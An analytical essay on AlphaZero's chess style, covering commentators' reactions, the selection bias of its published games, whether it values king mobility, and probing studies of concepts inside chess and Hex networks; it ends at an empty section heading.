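Ian Nepomniachtchi, a Russian grandmaster who had just tied for first place at the London tournament, was much less impressed. In *Nepomniachtchi on London, Carlsen & AlphaZero* (McGourty, 2017), he says people were "making a mountain out of a molehill". His main complaint was the unequal hardware, which the later games at unequal time largely address. He also doubted the talk of "human" moves, though he didn't mind if someone wanted to call a positional piece sacrifice human. He granted that AlphaZero played more boldly than the usual engines, whose games he described as 150 moves or more of mostly manoeuvring.

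Others found the moves very human and traced them to earlier players. Gregory Serper, a grandmaster, wrote *AlphaZero: Its Great Predecessors* about a month after the first games appeared. In one game, AlphaZero deliberately gave up its right to castle, because the centre was stable and Black's pieces were too cramped to threaten the king. It then advanced on the kingside. Alexander Alekhine, world champion for most of the years from 1927 to 1946, had beaten José Raúl Capablanca the same way in their last tournament game. In another game, AlphaZero used a pawn on b4, and later on b5, to paralyse Black's queenside, an idea Serper also found in a famous game more than a hundred years old.

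The quieter side of AlphaZero's play has precedents too. *045. AlphaZero nand AlphaZero* (2019), a post on a chess blog, agrees that AlphaZero resembles Kasparov but also compares it with his great rival Anatoly Karpov, who excelled at stopping an opponent's plans before they began. Tigran Petrosian, the world champion from 1963 to 1969, specialised in giving up a rook for a knight or bishop to gain lasting control of the position, as AlphaZero did in "Risky rooks".

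Sadler and Regan would hardly dispute this, since their book includes human games alongside AlphaZero's. In one, from 2007, the teenage Carlsen pushes his rook's pawn to h5 against the Grünfeld, puts a pawn on e5 to shut in a bishop, and exchanges rooks so that a badly placed black knight stays out of play. They say AlphaZero took the same approach in that position. In a game from 2000, Polgar ties down a king and a rook by placing her queen on f6, the same square AlphaZero's rook occupies in "Risky rooks".

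Sadler says the novelty was that many things he had considered incidental, which he would use if they came up but would not aim for, became the "centrepiece" of AlphaZero's strategy. His main example is restricting the enemy king. He also argues that players had lost faith in attack. Everyone knew the games of Alekhine and of Paul Morphy, the great attacker of the 1850s, but after twenty years of strong engines they had learned to say that such play "doesn't work and will never work". AlphaZero used it successfully against one of those engines. The London Review of Books likewise says many people thought Stockfish and similar programs had refuted the sacrificial style.

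This is a good answer to the objection that the ideas are old, but it changes the claim. If AlphaZero's contribution is to use familiar ideas more often, or to show that they succeed more often than people believed, then establishing it requires counts over many games rather than a few beautiful examples, and preferably a comparison with what strong players and other engines do in the same positions.

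When the interviewer asked whether the strategy was risky, Sadler agreed that the pawn sacrifices are, at least for people, but said that much of the rest is simple to carry out. The strategy may not be risky for AlphaZero itself, which lost only 6 of the 1,000 games in the main match.

### Which games people saw

The games that shaped AlphaZero's reputation were far from typical. The first ten published were all wins, from a match in which 72 of the 100 games were drawn. In 2018 DeepMind released another 210 games against Stockfish, which McGourty notes were the first to include draws and losses. Sadler's twenty favourites were placed first in that release, and he made videos about five of them. AlphaZero won four of those five (80%), compared with 15.5% of its games in the main match.

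If AlphaZero gives up a pawn and wins brilliantly, the game is likely to end up in a book or a video, but few people will look at a game where it gives up a pawn and draws after another hundred moves. So readers see the sacrifices that worked, along with the opponent's mistakes that helped them work. They may come to think that AlphaZero sacrifices in most of its games and that its sacrifices usually win.

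Some of the spectacular games also began from openings that AlphaZero had not chosen. "Long-term Sacrifice", one of the games on video, started from a set position in the Leningrad Dutch. In nearly all of the published chess games, the opponent was Stockfish. Regan attributes much of the excitement to a clash between a great attacker and a great defender. If Stockfish 8 was unusually prone to taking pawns and letting its pieces get shut in, AlphaZero would look more like a specialist in restricting enemy pieces than it would against other opponents.

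This objection applies less to Sadler and Regan than to most readers, because they had access to more than two thousand games. If the results resembled those of the main match, most of these games were draws. Sadler says that AlphaZero imposed its style "across a very wide range of positions and openings", and one of the five games he chose for the videos is a draw. But this is the impression of an expert who was looking for themes. Sadler and Regan's figures on king mobility are more useful here, because other people can check them.

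Nielsen raises a different problem, which is that AlphaZero's favourite defence as Black does not fit its reputation as an aggressive player. He thinks that the first ten games strongly influenced that reputation, and that the games of 2018 still support it. When White opens with the king's pawn, however, AlphaZero's favourite reply leads to the Berlin Defence, one of the most solid openings in chess. Vladimir Kramnik used it in 2000 to take the world title from Kasparov, whose attacks failed against it. McGourty reports that the Berlin was the most common position after three moves by each side in AlphaZero's training games, both four hours into training and at the end. Nielsen sees no reason for this choice except that the Berlin is a good opening, perhaps the best.

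Regan had noticed something similar, and she answers that AlphaZero can start quietly and still build up an attack. "Endgame class", with its sacrificed pawn and trapped king, began as a Berlin Defence. The preference is also fairly weak. Regan says that AlphaZero's percentages for the main first moves are close together, and in the sample search she and Sadler print, the network gives Black 44.9% after 1.e4 e5 and 43.1% after 1.d4 d5.

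AlphaZero's training rewards results and favours neither risk nor caution, so its choice of the Berlin is puzzling only if we assume that it aims to attack. Black starts with an expected score below one half, so a reliable draw is an improvement and a solid opening makes sense. With White, or once an opponent's pieces have become passive, keeping up the pressure may score better than winning back a pawn.

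## Does AlphaZero value king mobility?

Sadler and Regan supported most of their themes with annotated games, but for king mobility, the number of squares a king can move to, they also had statistics. Peter Heine Nielsen, reporting their result in his article on Magnus Carlsen and AlphaZero, wrote that AlphaZero seems to value king mobility much more than traditional engines do. The difference appears late in its games, as one would expect, but also in the opening, when AlphaZero tends to have more free squares around its king.

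Nielsen reports the direction of the difference but not its size, and he doesn't give the number of games or define the opening stage. Saying that AlphaZero "values" king mobility is also an interpretation, because a count of free squares only describes where the kings stood, and a program can reach such positions without looking for them.

AlphaZero's kings could be more mobile than Stockfish's even if AlphaZero gave mobility only slight weight, because traditional engines give little direct reward for keeping squares free for the king. *evaluate.cpp*, a copy of Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation code that probably comes from a later version than 8, has mobility bonuses for knights, bishops, rooks and queens but not for kings. It evaluates the king mainly through king safety, which includes weights for enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king. Evert, in *Mobility Evaluation*, a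 discussion among chess programmers, says that king mobility can be part of king safety if the engine considers how crowded the king is.

### Carlsen's two castling decisions

Nielsen illustrates the count with two of Carlsen's games from 2019. In both, Carlsen played White and castled queenside, which puts the king on c1 and a rook on d1.

The first was against Levon Aronian in Zagreb. White had always castled kingside in this position before, but Carlsen castled queenside on move 15. His king could then move to four squares (b1, b2, c2 and d2), while Aronian's king on g8 could move to only two (f8 and h8). A few months later, on the Isle of Man, Carlsen castled queenside on move 11 against Fabiano Caruana. His king had the same four squares, and Caruana's had only h8.

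It helps to count White's alternatives in the same way:

| White's king | Free squares against Aronian | Free squares against Caruana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays on e1 | 4 | 3 |
| Castles queenside | 4 | 4 |
| Castles kingside | 1 | 1 |

(Against Caruana, White would first have had to move the bishop on f1.)

Most players would consider a king on g1 safe behind three unmoved pawns with a rook next to it, but that king has only one free square. The king on c1 had four, partly because White had no pawns on b2 and c2. Pawns there would have sheltered the king but taken away two of its squares. A king therefore often gains mobility as it becomes less safe in the traditional sense.

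Mobility can also make a king safer, though. A single rook on the back row can checkmate a king shut in behind its own pawns, so players often push one of those pawns to make an escape square. Sadler and Regan conclude, in Raymond Keene's summary, that AlphaZero keeps its own king safe, and Silver and colleagues list king safety among the human ideas AlphaZero discovered for itself. If so, AlphaZero must often find positions where its king is mobile but not in much danger, as Habu said of its king in shogi.

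The number of free squares can't fully explain Carlsen's choice. Against Aronian, his king already had four squares before it castled, so on this measure he had no reason to move it from the centre. Nielsen's other reasons are about attack. In earlier games where White castled kingside, Black gained time by threatening checkmate on g2, and White could not attack freely on that side because his own king was there. With the king on c1, White could advance the h-pawn and bring a rook to h3, and the weak pawn on c3 mattered less. Caruana's king had all its pawns in front of it but few pieces nearby to defend it.

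Aronian defended brilliantly, in Nielsen's view, and drew. Nielsen thinks it would be bold to call queenside castling better than the traditional plan, but he finds it interesting and says it leads to a far more complex game. He guesses that AlphaZero "might approve" of the move against Aronian. The two games are good examples of the count, but Carlsen played them, so they aren't evidence about AlphaZero's play.

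### Shutting in the other king

The theme also includes taking squares away from the opponent's king, as AlphaZero did in "Endgame class". Sadler and Regan take up the game on move 31, when White's king was on h2 and AlphaZero's was on e8. AlphaZero let White's knight take its a-pawn and pushed its g-pawn to g3, where it attacked f2 and h2. On move 46, AlphaZero gave check with a bishop on c4, which also covered e2 and f1. After that, White's king could only move between g1 and h1.

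AlphaZero could win without checkmate because White's king could not get out to help stop the c-pawn. In Sadler and Regan's continuation from the final position, the king moves to g1 and back to h1 while the pawn advances.

It is not obvious how to measure this confinement. One could count all the empty squares next to the king, or only those it can legally move to, which excludes squares the enemy attacks. In this game, the two methods give very different results:

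| Position in "Endgame class" | Empty squares next to White's king | Legal squares for White's king |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 31...c5 | 3 | 2 |
| After 34...g3 | 3 | 2 |
| After 47.Kg1 | 4 | 1 |

White's king had more empty squares around it at the end, but AlphaZero attacked three of the four. Nielsen's examples do not show whether the statistic counts all empty squares or only those the king can legally move to, because in both of Carlsen's positions all the empty squares next to the kings were safe. The choice could affect the results considerably, since counting legal squares partly measures how well the enemy pieces are placed, while counting empty ones measures how crowded the king is.

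When AlphaZero gave up the a-pawn and advanced the g-pawn, it limited where the opposing king could go over the next several moves, but neither count changed. The pawn closed two exits while it stood on g3, and twelve moves later the bishop closed the last one. By then AlphaZero's own king had four free squares. A statistic would have to count the squares a king can reach in, say, five moves to detect a plan like this.

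AlphaZero gained other advantages by sacrificing the a-pawn. White's knight ended up on the edge of the board, AlphaZero's pawns restricted White's bishop, and the a-file opened for AlphaZero's rook. The sacrifice is as consistent with a preference for active rooks as with a preference for confining the enemy king.

Confining the opponent's king doesn't guarantee a win, either. Nielsen describes a 2019 game in Stavanger in which Carlsen, playing White against Shakhriyar Mamedyarov, pushed his h-pawn to h6 and drove Black's bishop into the corner on h8. After Carlsen's 16th move, Mamedyarov's king had no legal moves, while Carlsen's had two. Mamedyarov was a pawn ahead and faced no immediate threat, but Nielsen considers his position strategically lost. Mamedyarov still drew in 46 moves.

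### What else could produce the statistic

Nielsen himself points out an alternative explanation. AlphaZero won far more games than it lost, and a checkmated king has no squares to move to. Even when the loser resigns before checkmate, its king is often already in trouble.

AlphaZero won 155 games of the main match, lost 6 and drew 839. To see how large this effect could be, suppose that late in a decisive game, the winner's king has four free squares on average and the loser's has two, while in draws both kings have three. Over the whole match, AlphaZero's king would then average 3.15 free squares and Stockfish's 2.85. The difference of 0.30 would come entirely from AlphaZero's better results, even if neither program gave any weight to king mobility.

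The figures from the opening are better evidence, because usually neither side is winning yet. But openings differ a lot in how much room they give the kings. In the best-known line of AlphaZero's favourite opening, the Berlin Defence, the players exchange queens on move 8 and Black recaptures with the king on d8. Black's king then has three free squares, compared with one for White's castled king. AlphaZero would therefore have the more mobile king in these games even if it chose the Berlin for its solid pawn structure.

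Castling has a similar effect. Behind unmoved pawns, a king that has castled kingside usually has one free square at first, while a king that has castled queenside has two if the square in front of the rook is empty. *Game Changer* has a chapter on opposite-side castling, with examples of AlphaZero castling queenside before an attack. If AlphaZero castles queenside more often than other engines because this leaves its kingside pawns free to attack, its kings will have more squares as a by-product. The same is true if it develops its pieces faster, since each piece that leaves the back row may free a square for the king.

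If Sadler and Regan compared the mobility of AlphaZero's king with that of Stockfish's in the same games, the difference could come from either program. If Stockfish tends to move its king into a corner, AlphaZero would appear to value king mobility even if it doesn't.

An unusual king position by itself is also not good evidence that an engine values king mobility. Sadler (2021), in *The Silicon Road to Chess Improvement*, gives examples from later engine games. In one, White's king goes from a3 on move 50 to a6 on move 68, deep in Black's half, with the queens still on the board. In another, a middlegame against Stockfish, Leela moves its king from g2 to h3, which Sadler calls an "exotic" location. That move reduced the king's mobility, from five legal squares on g2 to two on h3.

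Some of these explanations could be checked with the 220 games that DeepMind has published. Leaving out the decisive games would remove most of the effect of winning. Comparing only positions from the same opening, with the kings castled on the same side, would remove much of the effect of AlphaZero's choice of openings. Anyone could also give Stockfish 8 the positions in which AlphaZero was to move and see whether AlphaZero's choices leave its king more free squares than Stockfish's do. Both programs would then at least be choosing from the same legal moves.

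### Why free squares might be useful

If AlphaZero learned to prefer a mobile king, it probably did so because mobility helps with many plans. Something has instrumental value if it helps achieve a goal, whether or not it is valuable in itself. Money, for example, is useful for almost any goal. David Xu has discussed mobility in chess as a measure of instrumental value in a comment on an online forum. Edouard Harris describes POWERplay, a software tool that estimates the instrumental value a learning program can get from a given state.

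Free squares help a king mainly by giving it somewhere to go when it is attacked. Suppose each free square has an even chance of being under attack too, independently of the others. A king with one free square then has no escape half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for a king with two and one time in 16 for a king with four. Going from one square to two lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, but going from four to five lowers it by only about 3. The same reasoning applies to confining the enemy king, where taking away one of its last two squares matters more than taking away one of five.

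According to the Chessprogramming wiki, two early programs, Freedom and Papa, made mobility in general the main term in their evaluations. They divided the number of their own moves by the number of the opponent's. Applied only to the kings, this ratio would give Carlsen 2 against Aronian and 4 against Caruana.

All this makes it plausible that AlphaZero would learn to value a mobile king, but the argument has weak points. One is that some free squares are more useful than others. An article on The Chess Variant Pages argues that average mobility matters much less than attacking or defending the right square. For a king on g1, a mobility count treats free squares on h2 and f1 as equal, but if a rook gives check along the back row, h2 helps the king escape and f1 usually doesn't, because the rook attacks that square too.

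A strong opponent also closes the escape squares that matter most, while a free square would probably stay free against an opponent who moved at random. In "Endgame class", AlphaZero took away f1 just when White's king needed it. The squares in front of a king are often free because its pawns are gone, which also opens lines for the enemy's rooks and bishops. The made-up chances above don't account for this added danger. If removing a pawn adds one square but makes every square more likely to come under attack, the king may be worse off.

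A program that only maximised the difference in mobility would also play badly. It would give pointless checks, because a player in check usually has only a few legal moves. It might even stalemate its opponent, which leaves them with no legal moves, as checkmate does, but only draws the game.

Extra escape squares are useful mainly when a player can't tell which one the king will need. AlphaZero's search examines only some of the possible continuations, so free squares may help against threats it hasn't found. They would then be more useful to the raw network than to the full program, which can use search to check whether the king needs them.

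### Three separate claims

"AlphaZero values king mobility" could mean that its games contain mobile kings, that its evaluation of a position rises when its king gains free squares, or that its network contains something like a count of those squares. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Nielsen's report is about the games, and a program can end up with a mobile king for reasons other than valuing king mobility, as the Berlin Defence shows. Even if the network's value does rise with king mobility, the network might not represent the number of free squares. It might respond separately to missing pawns, developed pieces and enemy attacks, which together could have much the same effect. The network could also represent the number without using it to evaluate positions.

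McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues acknowledge in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) that their method of searching the network for human concepts shows correlation, not causation. Regressions of AlphaZero's value on Stockfish's mobility score are also limited here because that score probably leaves out the king.

### A test with paired positions

One could test whether king mobility affects AlphaZero's value estimate by comparing its estimates for pairs of positions that are as similar as possible except for the number of squares the king can move to. Jenner and colleagues used altered copies of chess puzzles similarly to study whether Leela looks ahead.

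It is hard to isolate the effect of king mobility because any change to the king's free squares also changes something else about the position. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on f1 and unmoved pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Moving the rook to e1 gives the king a second free square, but it also puts the rook on a different file. If AlphaZero assigns the new position a higher value, the reason might be that the rook is better placed.

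A second pair of positions can help separate the two effects. With White's king on h1, the same rook move does not change its number of free squares, because f1 is not next to h1. The change in value for this pair estimates how much the rook's new position is worth by itself. With made-up expected scores, the results might look like this:

| White's king | Rook on f1 | Rook on e1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
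| On g1 | 0.52 (1 free square) | 0.55 (2 free squares) | +0.03 |
| On h1 | 0.51 (1 free square) | 0.53 (1 free square) | +0.02 |

The rook move raises the expected score by 0.03 when it frees a square and by 0.02 when it doesn't, so the extra square appears to be worth 0.01. That may be an overestimate. A king on g1 protects the pawn on f2 and a king on h1 doesn't, so moving the rook away may hurt White more in the second pair. The test would therefore need several ways of freeing a square, such as pushing the h-pawn one square or moving an enemy bishop that covers an escape square. If the extra square appeared to help in every case, king mobility would be the most likely explanation.

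It would also need many positions. If the estimates typically varied by 0.05 from one position to another, the average over 400 unrelated positions would have a standard error of 0.0025. An effect of 0.01 would be clear in that sample, but with only 25 positions it could easily be due to chance.

The test is harder because AlphaZero's input includes the seven previous positions. If experimenters changed only the current position, a rook or pawn would seem to have jumped, so they would have to alter the earlier positions to match. The altered positions should also resemble ones from real games, since the network may misjudge strange positions for reasons unrelated to the king. McGrath and colleagues say the best current solution is a model that generates inputs with a chosen value of the concept. For king mobility, the model would produce realistic positions in which White's king has, say,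 one free square or four.

The same pairs could show which part of AlphaZero a preference comes from. If the value rises with the number of free squares, the network has learned to evaluate such positions more favourably. If only the policy prior changes, the network has learned to suggest moves that free squares for the king, perhaps by imitating earlier searches. If an effect appears in the raw network but disappears after a long search, the search corrects it. Giving the pairs to Stockfish 8 and converting its scores to expected scores would test whether AlphaZero values king mobility more than a traditional engine does.

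Nielsen's account combines two preferences, one for keeping one's own king mobile and one for confining the enemy king. Swapping the colours would separate them. They may differ in strength, since a program that usually has the initiative may gain much more by confining the opponent's king than by freeing its own.

Outsiders would have to test one of Leela's networks instead of AlphaZero's, and a positive result would show only that this kind of training can produce a preference for king mobility.

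## Can human chess concepts be found inside the network?

DeepMind's researchers could look for concepts directly in the activations that AlphaZero's network computes as it processes a position. McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched these activations for more than a hundred human concepts and published the final version of their study in *PNAS* in 2022. For the study, they trained a new network with the same design as the one that beat Stockfish 8, for a million steps instead of the original 700,000, and saved copies of it (checkpoints) during training.

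### How a linear probe works

A concept here is any rule that turns a position into a number. For example, whether the player to move has both bishops is a concept with the value 1 or 0. Mobility is more complicated because someone has to decide how to score it. McGrath and colleagues used the total score and sub-scores of Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation as concepts, and wrote another 116 themselves.

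They then tried to predict each concept from the activations with a linear probe, which is a simple regression. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations after one of the network's 20 blocks, the prediction is

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

and the regression picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise

average of (c − g(z))² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where c is the true value of the concept. The first part is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that makes most of the weights exactly zero, so the probe relies on only a small part of the activations. The strength of the penalty, λ, is whatever works best on positions that the regression has not used. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the sum into a probability. The network itself does not change.

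The probe is deliberately simple, because a more powerful model could work out mobility from the piece positions alone, and its success wouldn't be evidence about AlphaZero. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. A white pawn on g2 takes a free square away from a king on g1 but not from a king on c1, so no weighted sum of the raw input gives the king's mobility exactly. If a linear probe predicts mobility more accurately from a later block, the network has probably done some of the computation that combines the positions of the king and the pawn.

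The positions came from 100,000 random human games in the ChessBase archive. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates, fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They measured accuracy by r², the share of the variation in a concept that the probe predicts. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect prediction scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled the share of correct answers so that random guessing scores 0 and 90% correct scores 0.8.

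A high score means little without something to compare it with, so the study has three controls:

- A probe on the raw input. Material, for instance, is almost exactly a weighted sum of the input planes, so a probe can read it before the network has done anything.
- A probe on the untrained network. Even random calculations can make a concept easier to read.
- A probe with random numbers as its targets. Its r² was zero everywhere, so the probes were not just fitting noise.

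### What the network learns, when and where

McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each combination of concept, block and checkpoint, and plotted accuracy against training time and depth in the network in what they call "what–when–where plots". In many of these, accuracy is low in the raw input and the untrained network, and stays low until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training. After that, accuracy rises quickly with depth over the first blocks and levels off at around the tenth.

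Some concepts depart from this pattern:

| Concept | What the plots show |
| --- | --- |
| Threats (Stockfish's sub-score) | Accuracy rises during training, then falls as AlphaZero gets stronger |
| Material | After about 100,000 steps, harder to read from the later blocks |
| Imbalance (bonuses for combinations such as the bishop pair) | Readable from early blocks but not from the last |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Accuracy keeps rising through the whole network |

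McGrath and colleagues report an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score. At 0.75, the probe's typical error is half the typical variation in the score, so if scores usually differed from their average by two pawns, the probe would usually be off by about one. For mobility and king safety, they provide plots but no numbers, and both plots rise sharply at around 32,000 steps.

When a concept becomes harder for a linear probe to detect, the network may still store it in another form, or it may have replaced Stockfish's version with a better one, which seems likely for threats. The results explain less about the flat stretch after the tenth block. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside their list of concepts. They also looked for recurring patterns in the activations without specifying any concept in advance, but most of the patterns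 in the later layers remain unexplained.

The network settled on sensible openings at about the same time as it acquired the concepts. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the combined prior for four standard replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%. But the choice between equally good openings depended on the training run. Where Black can choose the Berlin Defence, two runs gave it priors of 93% and 89%, while two others gave it 6% and 8% and preferred 3...a6. Peter Heine Nielsen found AlphaZero's preference for the Berlin hard to reconcile with the program's reputation for aggressive play. That preference may be partly due to chance in the run that produced the match version.

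### Where the probe was most wrong

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the best probe for the total score made its largest errors, about one position in 2,000. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position much more highly than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured.

Stockfish's formula can ignore pending captures because the quiescence search plays them out first. AlphaZero has no extra search of this kind, so its network needs to account for pending captures when it evaluates a position. The probe was trained to imitate Stockfish's formula, but it inherited some of the network's sensitivity to these captures. These "errors" are thus cases where AlphaZero's network probably evaluated the position better than the formula did. Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, quotes the researchers' remark that this was the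 first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, so they did not select it for its tidy result.

### Is king mobility among the concepts?

None of the concepts in McGrath and colleagues' tables counts the squares a king can move to. They describe Stockfish's mobility sub-score without specifying which pieces it covers, but the surviving Stockfish code leaves the king out. The nearest concept is *num_king_attacked_squares*, which presumably counts the squares around a king that the other side attacks.

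The number of attacked squares around a king differs from the number of squares the king can move to. A king on g1 behind three unmoved pawns, with a rook on f1, can move only to h1, while a king alone in the middle of an open board can move to eight squares. If the opponent attacks none of the squares around either king, the count of attacked squares is zero for both. High accuracy on this concept would therefore be weak evidence about king mobility.

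Anyone could test for king mobility in one of Leela's networks, because the concept takes only a few lines of code to define. Comparing the results with those of a probe trained on the raw input would be very important. Most kings in human games castle and then have few free squares, so a probe could do fairly well just by checking whether the king is on g1.

### Does the network use what the probe finds?

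A network can compute something that never affects its output. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing model's internal reasoning, describes such information as present but "never read from". A probe may also detect something other than the concept it was trained on. In human games, a player with more developed pieces usually has greater mobility too, so a successful mobility probe might partly be measuring development. McGrath and colleagues went beyond probing by regressing AlphaZero's value on Stockfish's sub-scores, but this also shows only a correlation.

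One way to test whether a program uses a concept is to set up positions that it can win only by applying that concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, did this in Hex, with the strongest of the AlphaZero-style programs that Jones had trained for a 9×9 board. They chose nine concepts that people teach to new players. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, and the pieces connect.

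For each concept they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without, and trained probes on each layer at 21 checkpoints. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way. The scrambled boards contain the same information but no longer mean anything in Hex, so the relevant measure is how much better a probe does on the real boards. They also built 100 test boards per concept. On a bridge board, for example, the opponent attacks the bridge, and the program loses unless it completes the connection.

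By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all the concepts that help a player connect. The search began to pass them about halfway through training, before the raw network did, and test results began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them. This fits how AlphaZero trains its priors on the results of its searches.

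The program did worse with "dead" cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. Even at the end of training, it played in one in a quarter of the tests. Hex players learn never to waste a move this way, but AlphaZero's training penalises a wasted move only if it changes the result. A concept can therefore be correct and useful to people even if training does little to teach it to the program.

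These tests are better evidence than a probe alone that the program uses a concept. But Lovering and colleagues point out that on every board that tests a connection, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so a program with only a general habit of blocking such chains would also pass. The researchers also did not check whether the program makes mistakes on the boards where the probe fails to find the concept.

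A more direct test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), which studies networks that plan delivery routes, first uses a probe to find the information and then intervenes to test whether the network relies on it. It cites Jenner and colleagues' work on Leela as a model for this approach.

The probe can supply the intervention. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks trained on Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces, and on variants with altered rules. A probe for "this square holds an opponent's piece" has a list of weights, w. Adding a multiple of them to the activations h,

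h → h + γw

makes the network predict moves as if the piece were there. The researchers set γ to 5 and made the change in all eight layers. A probe trained on ordinary Othello worked about as well on one of the variants as that variant's own probe, although the two lists of weights were only moderately similar. Two representations can thus look rather different and still do the same job.

For AlphaZero, the equivalent would be to add the weights of a mobility probe to the activations and see whether the network's value estimate rises. Even a clear rise might not be due to mobility, because the change might also alter how the network represents development, or push the activations into a range that never occurs in real games. For this reason, *The Weight of Silence* treats any single type of intervention as weak evidence and uses six types.

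Some human concepts have passed a test of this kind in Leela. When Sandmann and colleagues made the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it chose different moves. A network packs many features into overlapping sets of activations. Lin and colleagues used a method that separates these features, so they did not need to pick concepts in advance. One feature they found, the squares a particular bishop can reach, is a basic form of mobility. Stockfish's mobility score adds up something similar over several pieces, so a network could use the mobility of individual pieces without computing a total.

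### The wrong yardstick

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to test. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe studying the machine through human knowledge as a bias, because it hides whatever people don't already know. Using positions from human games adds to the problem, because AlphaZero may handle the positions it reaches in its own games differently.

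The formula for a concept can also capture it poorly. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) tested this in Stockfish 14.1, which had both a handcrafted evaluation and a neural network. They evaluated 100,000 positions from a Leela dataset with both, and probed the network at its input and after its first hidden layer. The probes predicted every concept more accurately after that layer. Accuracy for "winnable", a correction for endgames that are hard to win, more than quadrupled, while accuracy for space hardly changed.

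King safety matched poorly. Pálsson and Björnsson measured its importance by the average rise in r² when king safety is added to a regression that predicts the evaluation. The rise was 0.086 for the handcrafted evaluation and only 0.019 for the network. The gap was smaller for mobility, with rises of 0.035 and 0.023. Yet the network was clearly good at judging attacks. In positions where the two evaluations strongly disagreed, the handcrafted evaluation often exaggerated the danger from a queen or rook that could attack the king at once, and the network was more realistic. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network has its own, better way of evaluating king safety.

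A low score for king safety in AlphaZero could likewise mean either that the network gives king safety little weight, or that it evaluates king safety well and Stockfish's formula does not.

The share of the network's evaluation that the handcrafted concepts explain is less certain. Pálsson and Björnsson put it below 50%, but their importance figures for all 13 concepts, which should add up to that share, total 75%. Either way, the old formula does not account for a substantial part of the evaluation. Some of that part concerns tactical threats such as forks, where one piece attacks two others. Stockfish's network does not predict moves, so a network can learn to spot such threats from evaluation alone.

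Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), used concepts that experts had labelled by hand. They studied the largest of Ruoss and colleagues' searchless transformers. Their probes learned six concepts from a standard collection of test positions. The researchers then tried them on 240 new positions, 40 per concept, from Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. Players can't rely on memorised openings there, but the general principles still apply. The most accurate of their three types of probe gave these results:

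| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts (secure advanced squares) | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. Their summary gives the drop as 10–20%, but in this table it averages about 8 percentage points, and accuracy stays well above the 50% expected from guessing. With 40 positions per concept, a single figure could easily be off by five points. The probes were also trained only on standard chess, so part of the drop may come from the probes rather than the network. The results suggest that the concepts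 carry over to unfamiliar positions, but imperfectly.

They also found that accuracy fell with depth, from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, and they describe the later layers as increasingly "alien". McGrath and colleagues give a less dramatic explanation for AlphaZero's later blocks, which may be enough here too. They suggest that near the end, the network has to choose a move and no longer needs a general description of the position. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that concepts that decide the game at once were easiest to read from the last layers, and longer-term ones from the middle layers. They saw a similar order in the chess plots, where check is easiest to read late and material early.

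### Moves with no reason except that they work

The writer Gwern raised a more basic objection in a LessWrong discussion of the study by McGrath and colleagues. People are good at chess and have studied it for centuries, so it would be shocking if none of their concepts matched anything in AlphaZero. The match is also far from perfect, which leaves much of what the network computes unexplained, and some of the best moves may have no explanation.

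Gwern's example is the endgame database, or tablebase. Tablebases contain the solution to every endgame with up to seven pieces, according to *Road to Perfection* (2021), which checks Leela against them. A program builds one by working backwards from the final positions, without any notion of an active king or a weak pawn. People can often describe the winning moves in those terms. But sometimes the database moves a king one square towards the opponent only because this wins 20 moves later, when the king lands on exactly the right square. Gwern writes that such a move is best "because it works". As programs become stronger, more of their moves might be like this.

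In the same discussion, one of the researchers modestly described the study as "meta-interpretability", an investigation of whether such a network can be interpreted in principle. Mini is more impressed, because AlphaZero never saw a human game and still arrived at fairly interpretable abstractions. Mini takes this as some support for the idea that different learners tend to find the same concepts in the same world, but concedes that chess is something of a toy example.

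Gwern is right that an r² of 0.75 leaves a large gap, but the exposed queens show that some of it comes from Stockfish's formula, which ignores things any human player would see. The database is also a poor model of the network because it stores an answer for every position, whereas AlphaZero's network has to handle positions that were not in its training data. It can do this only by using regularities that many positions share. People may not have names for these regularities, and the later blocks, which are still unexplained, could contain many unnamed ones.

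The comparison fits the search better. A search can choose a move because every alternative fails to a particular reply, and then the full explanation is the list of variations. AlphaZero's 30.d5 in "Exactly how to attack" makes sense in human terms because it opened a diagonal towards Black's king. But many moves open diagonals, and it took a search to establish that the idea worked here.

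## How much does it value material, mobility and king safety?

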